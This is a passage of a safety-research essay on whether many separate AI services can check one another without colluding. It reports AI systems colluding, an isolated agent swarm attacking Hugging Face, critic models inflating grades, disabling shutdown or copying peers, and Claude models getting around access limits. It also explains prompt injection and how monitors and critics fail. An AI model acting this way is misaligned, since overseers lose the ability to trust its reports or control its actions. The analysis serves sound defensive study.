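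METR's findings fit Drexler's forecast fairly well. AI is speeding up AI research at a company where people still choose the aims, and this hasn't required one machine that rewrites itself. But the findings also make his concession about a runaway leader more important. If one developer doubles its pace while its rivals don't speed up, its lead grows each year by a year's progress at the old pace. If they all speed up equally, its lead doesn't grow. We can't tell which is happening from a detailed study of one company.

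Growth rates also depend on what people choose to do. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that in September, during METR's assessment, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. If every developer did so, people would have more time to prepare. If only the careful ones did, a reckless developer would take the lead sooner or, if already ahead, extend its lead faster.

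### Who holds the computing power

A superintelligent agent might start with 0.1 per cent of the world's AI capacity, but one that arises inside a leading company may be able to use a much larger share, at least until somebody notices. How much it could gain by capturing one owner of AI capacity depends on how many owners there are.

Computing power for AI is quite concentrated. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues estimated that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing performance in their data set, and China about 15 per cent. Companies owned 80 per cent of the total, up from 40 per cent in 2019. The data covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, so the exact shares are uncertain.

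Concentrated ownership makes capture easier. If 999 owners held equal shares of the capacity outside the agent's control, the agent would need to take over about 499 of them to reach half of the total. If five companies each held 15 per cent of the total, taking over four would give it more than half. The agent might need to persuade only a few executives or break into a few networks, although large companies can afford much better security than small ones.

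Drexler thinks his model is compatible with AI capabilities being either concentrated or spread among many organisations. When he wrote, many independent groups were doing AI research, but he expected automation to increase the advantages of large companies with their own tools. He notes that concentrating capabilities makes central control easier. Dividing complementary capabilities among organisations would make each dependent on the others and give them a reason to be open with one another. An agent that captured one organisation would have only part of what it needed. But the computers would have to be divided as well as the software, because an owner with enough computing power could train its own version of whatever it lacked.

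The hypothetical country may have little control over any of this. If the estimates by Pilz and colleagues are roughly right, all countries other than the United States and China together have about a tenth of the world's AI supercomputing performance. Many of the country's several thousand services would then run in foreign data centres, on models that foreign companies own. An agent that captured one of those companies could gain control of the hospitals' services without breaking into the hospitals' own systems.

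## Whether the separate systems would collude

An agent that breaks into a foreign data centre still has to get past the systems watching it. In the hypothetical country, one service looks for unusual network traffic, another checks how ministries spend their computing budgets, and a third criticises plans before officials read them. To take over, the agent would need these services to stay silent or help. If they report what they find, people get a warning from systems that may be about as capable as the agent. But if they collude with the agent, each additional service makes it stronger, and the country would be safer with fewer.

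Drexler's method for getting trustworthy answers from untrusted systems depends on how people arrange those systems. He looks for conditions that would make collusion a losing strategy even for a superintelligent system that cared only about itself.

### Conditions that help or hinder collusion

In 2019 Drexler listed conditions that make collusion easier and opposite conditions that disrupt it. He also gave ordinary engineering reasons for building systems under the conditions that disrupt collusion. His 2025 restatement, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, makes clear that each of those conditions has a matching engineering reason.

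| | Makes collusion easier | Disrupts collusion | Ordinary reason to build it that way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Few systems | Many systems | Competing proposals give better answers |
| Refusals | Collusion survives some refusals | One refusal ruins it | Any one critic can catch a bad answer |
| Similarity | Shared histories and aims | Different histories, opposed aims | Proposers and critics have opposed tasks |
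| Contact | Any system can reach any other | A few limited channels | Fewer unwanted dependencies |
| Repetition | Repeated decisions that others can see | Single decisions, hard to observe | Frozen systems give stable results |
| Knowledge | Everyone knows the situation | Systems lack strategic knowledge | Training can cover just what the task needs |

Collusion is easier between systems that interact repeatedly, because they can reward cooperation and punish betrayal. A frozen system that answers one question and remembers nothing afterwards can do neither. Drexler adds that systems without access to a shared clock would find it hard to time a joint action.

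The 2019 argument was about "oracles", systems that only answer questions. In 2025 Drexler noted that an answer may be a plan, which extends the argument to the proposers and critics of an open agency. A scheming system has much more to gain from a bad plan for a ten-year project than from a bad answer to a chemistry question.

The knowledge condition looks the hardest to meet. A network defender has to know about attackers and other AI systems, and large language models learn from much of what people have written. Drexler accepts that such models will share much of their knowledge, but replies that this weakens only one of six obstacles to collusion. He also considers better alignment, or making AI systems' aims fit what people want, extremely important, but he claims that people can use advanced AI safely before anyone has perfected alignment.

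### Twenty systems and one defector

Suppose a plot needs all 20 of a ministry's systems, and a single refusal would expose it. Each system expects every other to join with probability p, independently. A system that joins then expects the plot to hold with probability

p^(20 − 1) = p^19

If p is 0.9, the plot holds with probability 0.9^19, or about 14 per cent. If p is 0.99, it holds about 83 per cent of the time. A rise of only nine percentage points in each system's confidence in the others therefore makes the plot likely to hold instead of unlikely.

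Whether 14 per cent is low enough to deter a system depends on the stakes. Let G be what it gains from success and L what it loses by exposure, compared with staying honest. Joining pays only if

p^19 > L / (G + L)

If the gain G equals the loss L, each system must be at least 96.4 per cent sure of each of the others. But if the gain is nine times the loss, 89 per cent is enough, and a system would join a plot even if it expected the plot to fail six times in seven.

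The result depends heavily on the assumption that the plot needs every system. If the plot could survive up to four refusals among the other 19 systems, it would succeed about 96 per cent of the time at p = 0.9. One critic of Drexler's list pointed out that dictators purge their inner circles to keep them small, because a plotter in a larger circle can more easily gather enough allies. So a large number of systems protects people only if one honest system can stop the others, which requires that it can report directly to a person who will act on the report.

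The systems' independence matters just as much. If the 20 systems are copies of one model and all decide the same way, the probability that they all collude stays at 0.9 however many copies there are. A buyer whose services all run on one model may therefore have only one independent check while believing it has 20. Drexler agrees that people must sometimes treat copies as a single source of information, and he wants the systems that criticize proposals to differ from those that make them.

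### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky expects even very different systems to make similar decisions. In an online exchange with Drexler, he imagined 20 entities much smarter than people that would all do better by cooperating than by betraying one another. He saw "a certain hubris" in thinking people could get them to betray one another. Each could work out how the others probably reason, and cooperate with those it expected to cooperate in return. This doesn't require messages or repeated meetings, so restricting contact might not prevent it. People couldn't take part because they can't predict such systems well enough. Yudkowsky added that if people could predict them that well, they could negotiate with one system and wouldn't need 20.

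He expects p to be very close to 1. If p is 0.999, the plot holds 98 per cent of the time.

Drexler replied that this was not an argument with explicit assumptions. He quoted the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who observed that worries about collusion led people to dismiss otherwise promising approaches. Drexler wanted "something like a theorem" before anyone dismissed a whole class of approaches. He claimed only that some arrangements of systems prevent collusion, so finding an arrangement that fails doesn't refute his claim. Yudkowsky granted that some possible set of 20 superintelligences would include one that betrayed the rest, but he doubted that people could find such a set with present training methods, which produce networks nobody understands.

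Drexler is right that nobody has shown collusion to be inevitable. But as another participant told him, people who must choose an approach need to know how likely it is to work, not just that it could. Drexler answered that they don't have to choose, because safeguards against collusion can be added to efforts to make each system trustworthy.

Yudkowsky's argument also depends on the systems predicting one another very accurately. Greater capability should make a system better at predicting others, but may also make the others harder to predict. Each system also has to recognise when an opportunity to collude is real. People can put the same question to a frozen copy thousands of times and include planted cases where collusion would be tempting. A system that couldn't tell these tests from real work would risk exposure, and probably replacement, every time it tried to collude. That risk would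 deter a cautious system, though a superintelligent one might get good at recognising tests.

One commenter found Drexler's case convincing but thought it required careful design and large groups of systems. The commenter agreed with Yudkowsky that two systems debating each other without restrictions would become almost certain to collude as they grew more capable. The calculation supports this distinction, since each system in a pair needs the cooperation of only one other.

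### Whether the systems are rivals

Systems that wanted incompatible things might have no reason to cooperate. One participant in the exchange argued that any two agents who want to remake the universe in different ways are playing a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Their alliances would last only until one was strong enough to defeat the other.

Another participant showed why this doesn't follow. Suppose systems A and B each assign a value of 1 to gaining control and 0 to everything else.

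| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A takes control | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B takes control | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| People switch both off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A and B's payoffs add up to 1 if either takes control and 0 if people switch both off, so the game isn't zero-sum. If they overthrow people together and then toss a coin for control, each can expect 0.5, which is better than being switched off. In a zero-sum game, B's victory would be worth −1 to A, so the coin toss would be worth 0 and A would have no reason to prefer it to being switched off.

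The first participant answered that the last row of the table hardly matters because somebody always wins in the long run, and that A could just as well ally with people against B. That is possible if people have something to offer and A trusts them to keep their word. But people who can switch A off are also a threat to B, which gives the two systems a reason to cooperate against people even if they are rivals, so the table seems to describe the situation better.

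The table would be different for bounded services. A critic whose task ends with its report would have 0 in every row and gain nothing from the coin toss. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether training gives systems lasting goals, which neither side settled.

Developers could also try to create opposed aims by giving a critic points for every fault it finds and taking the same number from the proposer. Yudkowsky accepted that two systems with exactly opposite goals might betray each other, but thought that producing them would take far more control over a system's goals than anyone has. His opponent said that reversing a goal is mathematically easy. That is true of a score, but a system trained on the reversed score may learn to find faults without adopting fault-finding as a lasting goal.

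### One system that never thinks about minds

Yudkowsky would rather build one system that thinks about a single engineering problem, such as how to build machines from individual molecules (nanotechnology). The system would not think about AI design, its programmers or any other minds. If it started to, an alarm would go off and the developers would abandon the project. If they only deleted the thought and continued, a later one would eventually fail to set off the alarm.

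Yudkowsky thinks that systems which watch one another for deceit are more dangerous, because their work requires them to think about minds, opponents and deception. This is a drawback of Drexler's approach, since a critic that understands how a planner might deceive officials also understands how to deceive them itself. Yudkowsky still thinks his own alternative is unlikely to work, and another participant doubted that the most useful inventions could be designed without thinking about minds at all.

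His approach might suit a country that needs one invention, but hardly one that wants several thousand services, because a translation system has to model human motives and a network defense system has to account for deceit. The alarm would also need a reliable way to detect what the system was reasoning about.

Yudkowsky also asked what people could do with systems too weak to cooperate with each other, given that somebody would build stronger ones, perhaps six months later. Drexler answered that people could use the weaker systems to prepare defences before then.

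### Prices as a test of silent cooperation

Economists can let AI systems set prices to test whether the systems cooperate without an agreement. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two language-model agents sell competing products for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profits. It was instructed to maximise long-run profit, and it could not contact its rival or know that the rival was an AI system. The researchers ran the market 21 times with each of two sets of instructions.

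Both sets led to prices above the competitive level. With one of them, total profits came close to what a monopolist owning both firms would earn. The agents tended to answer a price cut with cuts of their own, which faded over several rounds. To test why prices stayed high, the researchers rewound the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged substantially more. An August 2026 update of the paper found similar results with a newer model, GPT-5.2.

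These agents served the firms that used them and harmed customers, so they didn't collude against their own users. But they learned to cooperate with no contact except through the prices they set, which supports part of Yudkowsky's argument.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment that comes close to a direct test of Drexler's conditions. The experiment varied the number of sellers and the differences between them. A "patient" agent had instructions to maximise profit over a long period.

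| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal price data | 7% |
| One language model and one simpler learning program | 2% to 8% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |

Different aims, unequal information and larger groups all weakened cooperation, much as Drexler would expect. But three sellers kept prices higher than two did, although they took longer to settle. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one made almost no difference, because the larger one led and the smaller one followed. A ministry that checks a large model's plans with a smaller model of the same sort shouldn't count on the difference in size to prevent collusion. How much a mixture of pricing systems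 helps is also unclear, since Fish and colleagues found that prices stayed high despite it.

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) found that agents selling identical products kept prices high if they saw the full history of their rivals' prices and set a new price every round. Agents that worked from summaries and revised their pricing only every 25 rounds moved towards competitive prices when they faced one another. When one agent of each type shared a market, the agent with the full history could hold a high price while the other learned to charge slightly less, and both prices stayed above cost. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an auditor has to examine how a firm deploys its agents as well as the model and its instructions. These results are fairly encouraging for Drexler's approach, because people can decide what their services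 see and how often they act.

### Agents that were meant to work alone

Restricting contact between systems helps only if the restrictions work. In 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a very difficult cybersecurity test, intending each to work alone. METR (2026) investigated and found that about 1,200 of them had communicated, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to join an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), the agents organised themselves into a hierarchy, with one assigning jobs to the others.

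Any of the 1,200 agents could have defected and exposed the rest. *The Hugging Face Incident*, a website that explains the case, quotes three agents that considered warning people, but METR found no evidence that any agent tried. If each agent had independently had just a 1 per cent chance of warning someone, the chance of all 1,200 staying silent would have been about six in a million. So either the agents were extremely unlikely to warn anyone or their decisions were closely linked.

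The incident met most of the conditions that Drexler says make collusion easier. The agents came from one developer and had the same task, they could talk freely once they had found a channel, and the attack didn't need all of them. None of them was assigned to report the others either, so the case is weak evidence about what a critic assigned to find misconduct would have done. It is much stronger evidence that a developer can wrongly believe its systems are isolated, and that having many similar agents doesn't by itself produce a whistle-blower.

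### Models that protect other models

A critic could also go easy on another system without any agreement between them. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes experiments at two Californian universities in which seven leading models acted as critics. Each had to grade another model's work or manage the computer files that contained that model, and doing the job properly would cause the other model to be shut down. Nobody asked the critics to prevent the shutdown.

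All seven models sometimes protected another model by inflating its grades, disabling the shutdown mechanism or copying it to safety. When Gemini 3 Flash's records showed a good working relationship with the other model, it disabled the mechanism in 99.7 per cent of trials in one condition. Claude Haiku 4.5 more often refused the task openly and called the shutdown unethical. An open refusal is much less dangerous than a false grade, because people know that they need another critic.

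The wording of instructions can strongly affect results like these. Kahn also describes Google DeepMind research in which models hardly ever schemed to save themselves once researchers removed language stressing how important their goals were. The experiments on protecting other models didn't use such language, so that doesn't seem to explain their results.

*Peer Preservation in LLMs* repeated the tests on five models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and relationship. Critics again favoured the models they were judging, especially after a good working relationship, although the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from those in the original study by more than 20 percentage points. In another test, a human employee who would lose their job took the place of the other model. Across four models, the critics protected the human about as much as the AI system. This counts against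 the idea that AI systems feel a special loyalty to one another, but an official still could not rely on the critics for honest grades. In 99 per cent of the runs where Kimi K2.5, one of the models, misbehaved, its written reasoning contained both an acknowledgement of the conflict with its instructions and a justification for going ahead.

Drexler's condition on knowledge suggests a simple precaution. A ministry could keep critics from learning whose work they are judging, whether they have worked with that model before, and what will happen if the grade is low. This might not remove the problem, since the critics also protected models they had worked badly with, though less often.

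### When critics share a blind spot

Critics can also fail together when none of them means to deceive anybody. Suppose ten critics each catch a bad plan 30 per cent of the time. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one catches it is

1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 97 per cent

Now suppose that all ten critics share a blind spot that covers 40 per cent of bad plans. Together they cannot catch more than 60 per cent, however many critics the ministry adds. If each still catches 30 per cent overall, it must catch half of the plans outside the blind spot. Five such critics together catch 58 per cent, and ten catch 59.9 per cent. A hostile planner that discovered the blind spot could get every bad plan past the critics by keeping it inside the blind spot.

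Real models share many of their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to judge how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If k judges have an average correlation r between their errors, the number of independent votes they are worth is roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here r was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. With that correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. These sentence pairs can be ambiguous, so some answers counted as wrong may be reasonable disagreements with the majority.

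Problems with definite answers show a similar effect. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems and found 17, or 5.2 per cent, that every model got wrong. No method of voting or choosing among their answers could therefore get more than 94.8 per cent right. A statistical model based on the correlations between pairs predicted that all 67 would fail together on only about 2 per cent of the problems. Comparing critics only in pairs can thus make the whole group look safer than it is.

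Buying critics from different developers helps less than one might hope. For two critics that each accept a false claim with probability p, and whose errors have correlation r, the chance that both accept it is

p² + r × p(1 − p)

If two critics each accept 20 per cent of false claims and their errors are independent, they both accept 4 per cent of false claims. That rises to 9.8 per cent if their errors have a correlation of 0.36, and is still 8.2 per cent at 0.26. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) read the internal activity of 15 models and found that correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26 when they paired models from different families instead of the same one. Joint acceptance of false claims fell from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent with one way of reading the activity, but rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent with another. Joint acceptance ranged from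 0.5 to 29 per cent across individual pairs, so a buyer would do better to look for accurate critics than for critics from different families.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make more closely correlated errors. As critics improve, they will miss fewer bad plans, but they may increasingly miss the same ones.

People can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues give two models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If both models label both claims true, they must share at least one mistake. The check misses cases where both models confidently label the false claim true and the true claim false. Those cases would probably worry a ministry most.

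How people combine the critics' opinions also matters. For 98.4 per cent of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, less than the best single model's 90.5 per cent. The majority often outvoted the models that were right, because those that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option. Drexler's design avoids this by letting a single critic raise the alarm.

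But that rule produces false alarms. If ten critics each wrongly and independently object to 5 per cent of good plans, officials will receive an objection to about 40 per cent of the good plans. They would have to investigate every objection carefully enough to notice the rare one that was right.

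## Limits on who may command the services

Even if every critic misses a bad plan, it can be carried out only if the services accept the orders for it. A brilliant stranger can't withdraw money from other people's accounts, because the bank clerk checks who owns the account. In the same way, a superintelligent agent might know better than any minister how to run the hypothetical country's power stations, but the stations could still reject its orders if it lacked the authority to give them.

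Limits on authority mainly protect people from an agent that tries to seize their services. They don't apply to services that the agent builds and runs on its own computers, although the companies that sell it computing power could also check their customers. They also give no protection if a ministry chooses to make the agent its coordinator, because the agent's orders are then authorized.

### An order to a laboratory

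Suppose a university's AI agent is looking for a pancreatic cancer drug and asks another organisation's automated laboratory to make five grams of a new compound. AI services plan the steps, and robots at the laboratory do the chemistry. The laboratory has never dealt with this agent before.

The laboratory starts by checking the agent's identity. The agent signs its order with a secret cryptographic key, and the laboratory checks the signature against a public register, which lists the key as the university's. The signature proves that someone with the key sent this exact order, but not that the university wanted the compound or that nobody has stolen the key.

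The laboratory then checks whether the agent has permission for this particular action. The university may let its agent order compounds for cancer research, but not change the robots' programs or look at other customers' results. The law may also forbid the laboratory from making some compounds for anyone, even if the signature is valid.

A budget limits how much the agent can do with its permission. The university might allow $20,000 a month, and the laboratory might limit new customers to five grams each. A thief with the university's key could then spend only what was left of the month's allowance. But a limit on each customer doesn't stop somebody who can pose as many customers. An agent with 100 false identities could collect 500 grams.

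Because the compound is new, a chemist also has to approve the order. She should approve the exact version the robots will follow, because otherwise the agent could show her a harmless order and change it afterwards. Her approval is a weaker safeguard if she has 200 orders to check in a morning, or if a persuasive agent has won her trust.

The university and the laboratory also need to be able to revoke the permissions they have granted. Suppose that two hours into the work, the university discovers that someone has stolen its key and cancels the key. The robots' controller checks the register before every step, so it stops and puts the half-made compound into safe storage. If the permission also expires every hour unless a university official renews it, a thief who blocks the cancellation can keep using the robots for at most another hour.

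Several layers protect the laboratory well only if they fail independently. If five layers each miss one unauthorised order in ten, and their failures are independent, one order in 100,000 gets past all five. But suppose one administrator's account can change the settings of every layer, and one attacker in a hundred steals it. At least one attack in a hundred then succeeds, a thousand times as many, so a superintelligent agent would presumably target that account.

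### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The main rule for dividing authority is least privilege, which the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975. Every program and user should have only the permissions that the job requires. In the laboratory, the purchasing service can buy chemicals but can't move the robots, and the robots' controller has no access to the bank account. An attacker who takes over either service controls only part of the laboratory.

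Least privilege matters more now that many services run on the same general model, because permissions may be the main thing that stops a translator from acting as a planner. But somebody has to work out what each job needs. If the limits are too tight, work stops, and a busy administrator may respond by permitting everything. Coordinators are the hardest case because they need access to many services. A laboratory could grant its coordinator permissions for one step at a time and revoke them afterwards.

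A program can use its permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, on a computer that many customers shared. The compiler had permission to write in a protected directory, where it kept statistics about its own use. Customers could choose a file for it to write debugging information to. One customer chose the billing file, which was in the protected directory. The customer had no permission to change that file, but the compiler used its own permission to overwrite it. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy, meaning a trusted program that somebody leads into misusing its authority.

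The laboratory's purchasing service could become a confused deputy too. Suppose the university's agent may not buy a certain restricted chemical, but the purchasing service may. The agent adds a note to its order asking the laboratory to restock the chemical and send any surplus along with the compound. If the purchasing service checks only its own permissions, it will buy the chemical, and the supplier will see a genuine order from a licensed laboratory. To prevent this, a service acting for somebody else should use only the permissions that they both have:

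allowed actions = requester's permissions ∩ service's permissions

The symbol ∩ means the overlap of the two sets. The restricted chemical is outside the overlap, so the purchasing service refuses.

Language models are especially easy to turn into confused deputies because they receive both instructions and information as text. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev et al.) describes how an attacker can plant instructions in a web page or a shared database. An agent that reads them may act on them and reveal private data or authorise a fraudulent payment. One defence the paper cites is CaMeL, a system in which a separate program controls where information may go. Even if planted text fools the model, the program blocks any transfer that breaks its rules. This is much safer than relying on the model to detect every planted instruction, but it only works if people have written the right rules.

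### What a mathematical proof can guarantee

All these checks are software, and a superintelligent attacker would look for mistakes in them. Testing can find mistakes but can't show that none are left, because nobody can try every possible input. A mathematical proof can cover them all.

The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the core program that decides which other programs can use which parts of the memory and which devices. In 2009 a team at NICTA, an Australian research centre, completed a computer-checked proof that the kernel's roughly 8,700 lines of C code do exactly what its formal specification requires. Later proofs showed that it enforces access rights, so a program can't read or change another's memory without permission.

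Programs on seL4 hold their permissions as capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that identify an object and what the holder may do with it. Capabilities also help prevent the confused deputy problem, because a service can require customers to hand over a capability for any file they want it to change. Hardy's customer would have had no capability for the billing file.

The laboratory could run the service that reads orders and the controller that moves the robots as separate programs on seL4. Even if an outside agent gained complete control of the order-reading service, it couldn't alter the controller's memory. The theorem that guarantees this covers every program that could run on seL4, including one written by a superintelligence. Few other defences work equally well regardless of the attacker's intelligence.

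But the theorem holds only if its assumptions do. It has the form

hardware behaves as modelled, and the unverified startup code is correct ⇒ the kernel meets its specification

Hardware doesn't always behave as modelled. In 2014 researchers showed that repeatedly reading one row of cells in common memory chips could change the contents of neighbouring rows. A program could therefore alter memory it had no permission to write to, even if the kernel had no mistakes.

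The specification can also be wrong. If an engineer gives the order-reading service a capability to command the robots directly, the kernel will enforce that arrangement. Some of what people want is also hard to specify. One could prove that the robots never start without a signed approval, but not that the chemist was right to sign. Nor would the proof protect against an agent that persuades, bribes or threatens her into signing.

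The labor required has also limited formal verification. The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, and a full commercial operating system can have thousands of times as much code. AI systems that write proofs could greatly reduce that labor. Verifying a large neural network would still be hard, since nobody has a formal specification of good medical advice, for example. For now, engineers can do more by verifying the surrounding software that controls what an AI service can reach.

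### Identification for AI agents

The laboratory's first check requires a register of agents that the laboratory can trust. Tomašev and colleagues propose a central, tamper-proof directory that gives each agent a lasting cryptographic identifier and links it to the verified legal identity of its owner. An agent without an owner couldn't take part. The same rule would apply to agents that other agents create, so people could trace any action back to a person or company.

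An identifier shows who is responsible, but the laboratory also wants to know whether the agent is qualified. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by much the same group, recommends establishing trust with verifiable credentials. These are digitally signed statements from somebody the laboratory already trusts. A medicines regulator could sign one confirming that the university may order experimental drugs. The laboratory would then check the signature without contacting the regulator about each order.

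Software is harder to identify than people because it can copy itself. The number of keys in use does not show how many agents there are, since two copies can share one key and one agent can hold 100. Linking keys to owners helps, because a laboratory can then set one budget for a university, however many agents the university runs. A superintelligent agent could still evade this limit by setting up companies or paying people to register as owners. That would take time and leave records, which might give investigators a chance to notice.

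Identification could deter carelessness by the university, which would have to pay for any harm. It wouldn't deter a runaway agent with no owner, but the agent couldn't order from any laboratory that requires an identifier. That protection depends on how many laboratories take part, because if one in fifty accepts anonymous orders, the agent will use that one.

### Agent economies with rules

Tomašev and colleagues designed these measures for patchwork AGI, general capability that arises in a network of agents. They argue, mainly on economic grounds, that it may come before any single general system. The most advanced models are too expensive for most tasks, so buyers choose cheaper specialists, and developers build systems that send each task to a suitable agent. Shared communication standards let agents find and hire one another. If connecting agents becomes very cheap, they think the network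 could grow faster than the infrastructure for keeping it safe.

The hypothesis is weaker if one general model becomes cheap enough to use for nearly everything. But many copies of that model, with different tools and permissions, could still do together what no single copy could. To detect this, Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for groups that routinely solve tasks none of their members can solve alone, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information.

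They propose that agents trade with one another inside a sandbox, a controlled environment separated from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure. People would define and monitor every channel in or out. The university's agent could negotiate with dozens of laboratories inside the sandbox, but an order that starts real robots would have to pass through a checkpoint.

Market rules would shape how agents behave inside. Agents would register for roles such as data analyst, which would determine the databases and tools they could use. Small taxes on each transaction would discourage them from flooding others with requests. Safety checks may make agents slower and more expensive, so safety certificates would have to let safer agents charge higher prices. Otherwise, careless agents would drive them out of the market.

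An agent would also leave a deposit before taking on high-stakes work, and lose it if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. Let G be what the agent gains by cheating undetected, d the chance of detection and S the deposit. If detection costs the agent its deposit and its gain, cheating doesn't pay when

S > G × (1 − d) / d

If an agent has a 50 per cent chance of being caught cheating, its deposit must exceed the gain to deter it, and if the chance is 10 per cent, the deposit must be more than nine times the gain. Deposits might therefore keep agents from skipping quality checks, but no affordable deposit would deter an agent that expected to gain control of a country. Reputation has a similar weakness, because an agent's record of honesty in small transactions is poor evidence of what it would do with much more at stake.

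Overseers would have a permanent log of transactions. Each entry would contain a short code computed from the entry before it, so anyone who changed an old entry would have to change all the later ones. Automatic circuit breakers could slow particular agents or pause all non-essential activity in response to warning signs, such as a sudden rise in transactions or one group of agents taking most of the computing power. Tomašev and colleagues would keep the thresholds for these breakers secret and change them, since agents might learn to stay just below a known threshold. Stopping an agent would also mean tracking down every task it had passed to others.

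They suggest that a network of agents may be easier to govern than a single general system, because people can regulate visible transactions without understanding what goes on inside a model. This seems right for orders and payments, but it is less reassuring for agents that cooperate silently, as the sellers in the pricing experiments did, because each transaction can look normal.

Some of the hardest problems arise at the boundary of the sandbox. A sealed economy would be fairly safe but almost useless, because its value comes from affecting the real world, and every channel through which it does so is also a possible way out. Tomašev and colleagues expect people to check the important actions that cross the boundary, but warn that a very capable system could overwhelm or manipulate the checkers.

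The institutions that run the market would also become targets. If powerful people or the patchwork AGI captured the central register and the overseers, they could switch the safeguards off or use them as weapons. The register could then reject the country's own ministries as unauthorised. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say that many of their measures still need development, so the proposal is closer to a research programme than a working defence.

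*Virtual Agent Economies* predicts that, without deliberate design, an agent economy will emerge with few barriers between it and the human economy. Trouble could then spread between the two, much as automated trading is thought to have triggered a sudden collapse in share prices in the "flash crash" of 2010. One possible barrier is a separate currency for agents, which regulators would let them exchange for only a limited budget of real-world actions. But no single company can create such a barrier, because a laboratory that accepts orders only through the restricted agent economy may lose customers to one that accepts them from anywhere.

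### A guardrail without goals

An order can come from the right agent, within its budget and permissions, and still be dangerous. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose that a separate AI system assess the action itself. They argue that an AI system needs intelligence, goals, and enough ways to act on the world to escape human control. Taking away any one of these should prevent most risks of escape.

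Bengio and colleagues would limit the knowledge and actions of narrow agents. Developers could train a system on data from one field, let it act only in that field, and restrict it to short-term planning. A system operating a drug-discovery robot, for example, would learn chemistry but little about people or computer networks, and could move only its own laboratory equipment. Bengio and colleagues don't think these limits remove all risk, and they warn that narrow systems might collude.

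To assess actions, they propose a "Scientist AI", which would have broad knowledge but no goals. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. It would serve as a guardrail, checking other systems' actions before they take effect. The guardrail would consider the plausible interpretations of a safety rule and block an action if

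P(action violates at least one plausible interpretation) > threshold

Suppose the rule forbids the laboratory from helping anyone make weapons. If the rule covers only finished weapons, the Scientist AI estimates a 0.1 per cent chance that the order violates it. If it also covers ingredients, the estimate is 3 per cent. With a threshold of 1 per cent, the second estimate is too high, so the laboratory refuses the order or refers it to a person.

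The threshold must account for the number of orders. If a laboratory accepts 10,000 orders a year, each with an independent 0.01 per cent chance of causing serious harm, the chance that at least one does so is about 63 per cent. A customer could also divide a dangerous project into many harmless-looking orders. The Scientist AI is designed to have no memory between questions, which makes it harder for it to pursue a plan of its own, so the laboratory would have to include the customer's previous orders in each question.

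Bengio and colleagues give several reasons to expect that such a system would stay free of goals. It would learn from a fixed set of data and get no reward for changing the world. People could ask it what would happen if nobody saw its answer, so that it couldn't try to make its prediction come true. Its training would also favour simple theories. Each extra bit needed to state a theory halves its initial probability, so adding a hidden agenda that took ten bits to describe would make a theory 1,024 times less likely at the outset.

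That last argument may be weaker than the number makes it seem. A theory of the world already has to describe people and other agents with goals, so including a hidden agenda might take fewer extra bits than it would if the theory had to describe goals from scratch. Bengio and colleagues say this risk needs more research.

Bengio and colleagues also say the guardrail must be at least as capable as the system it checks. Checking a superintelligent agent would therefore require superintelligent prediction without the goals, which is close to what Drexler hopes services can provide. They don't claim that the guardrail would guarantee safety, especially if the agent hides its goals. In the short term they would adapt existing language models, which they describe as not fully reliable.

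Somebody could also turn the Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent with a certain goal would do and then carrying out its answers. The guardrail would therefore need its own limits on who may question it and what they may ask.

### Three cases from 2026

Events in 2026 tested some of these layers, though only with existing models and human attackers. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where its Claude models worked around restrictions. In some, Claude reached data that required an access token or a fee, and in others it used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web-fetching tool. It also submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. Some cases involved websites of American government agencies.

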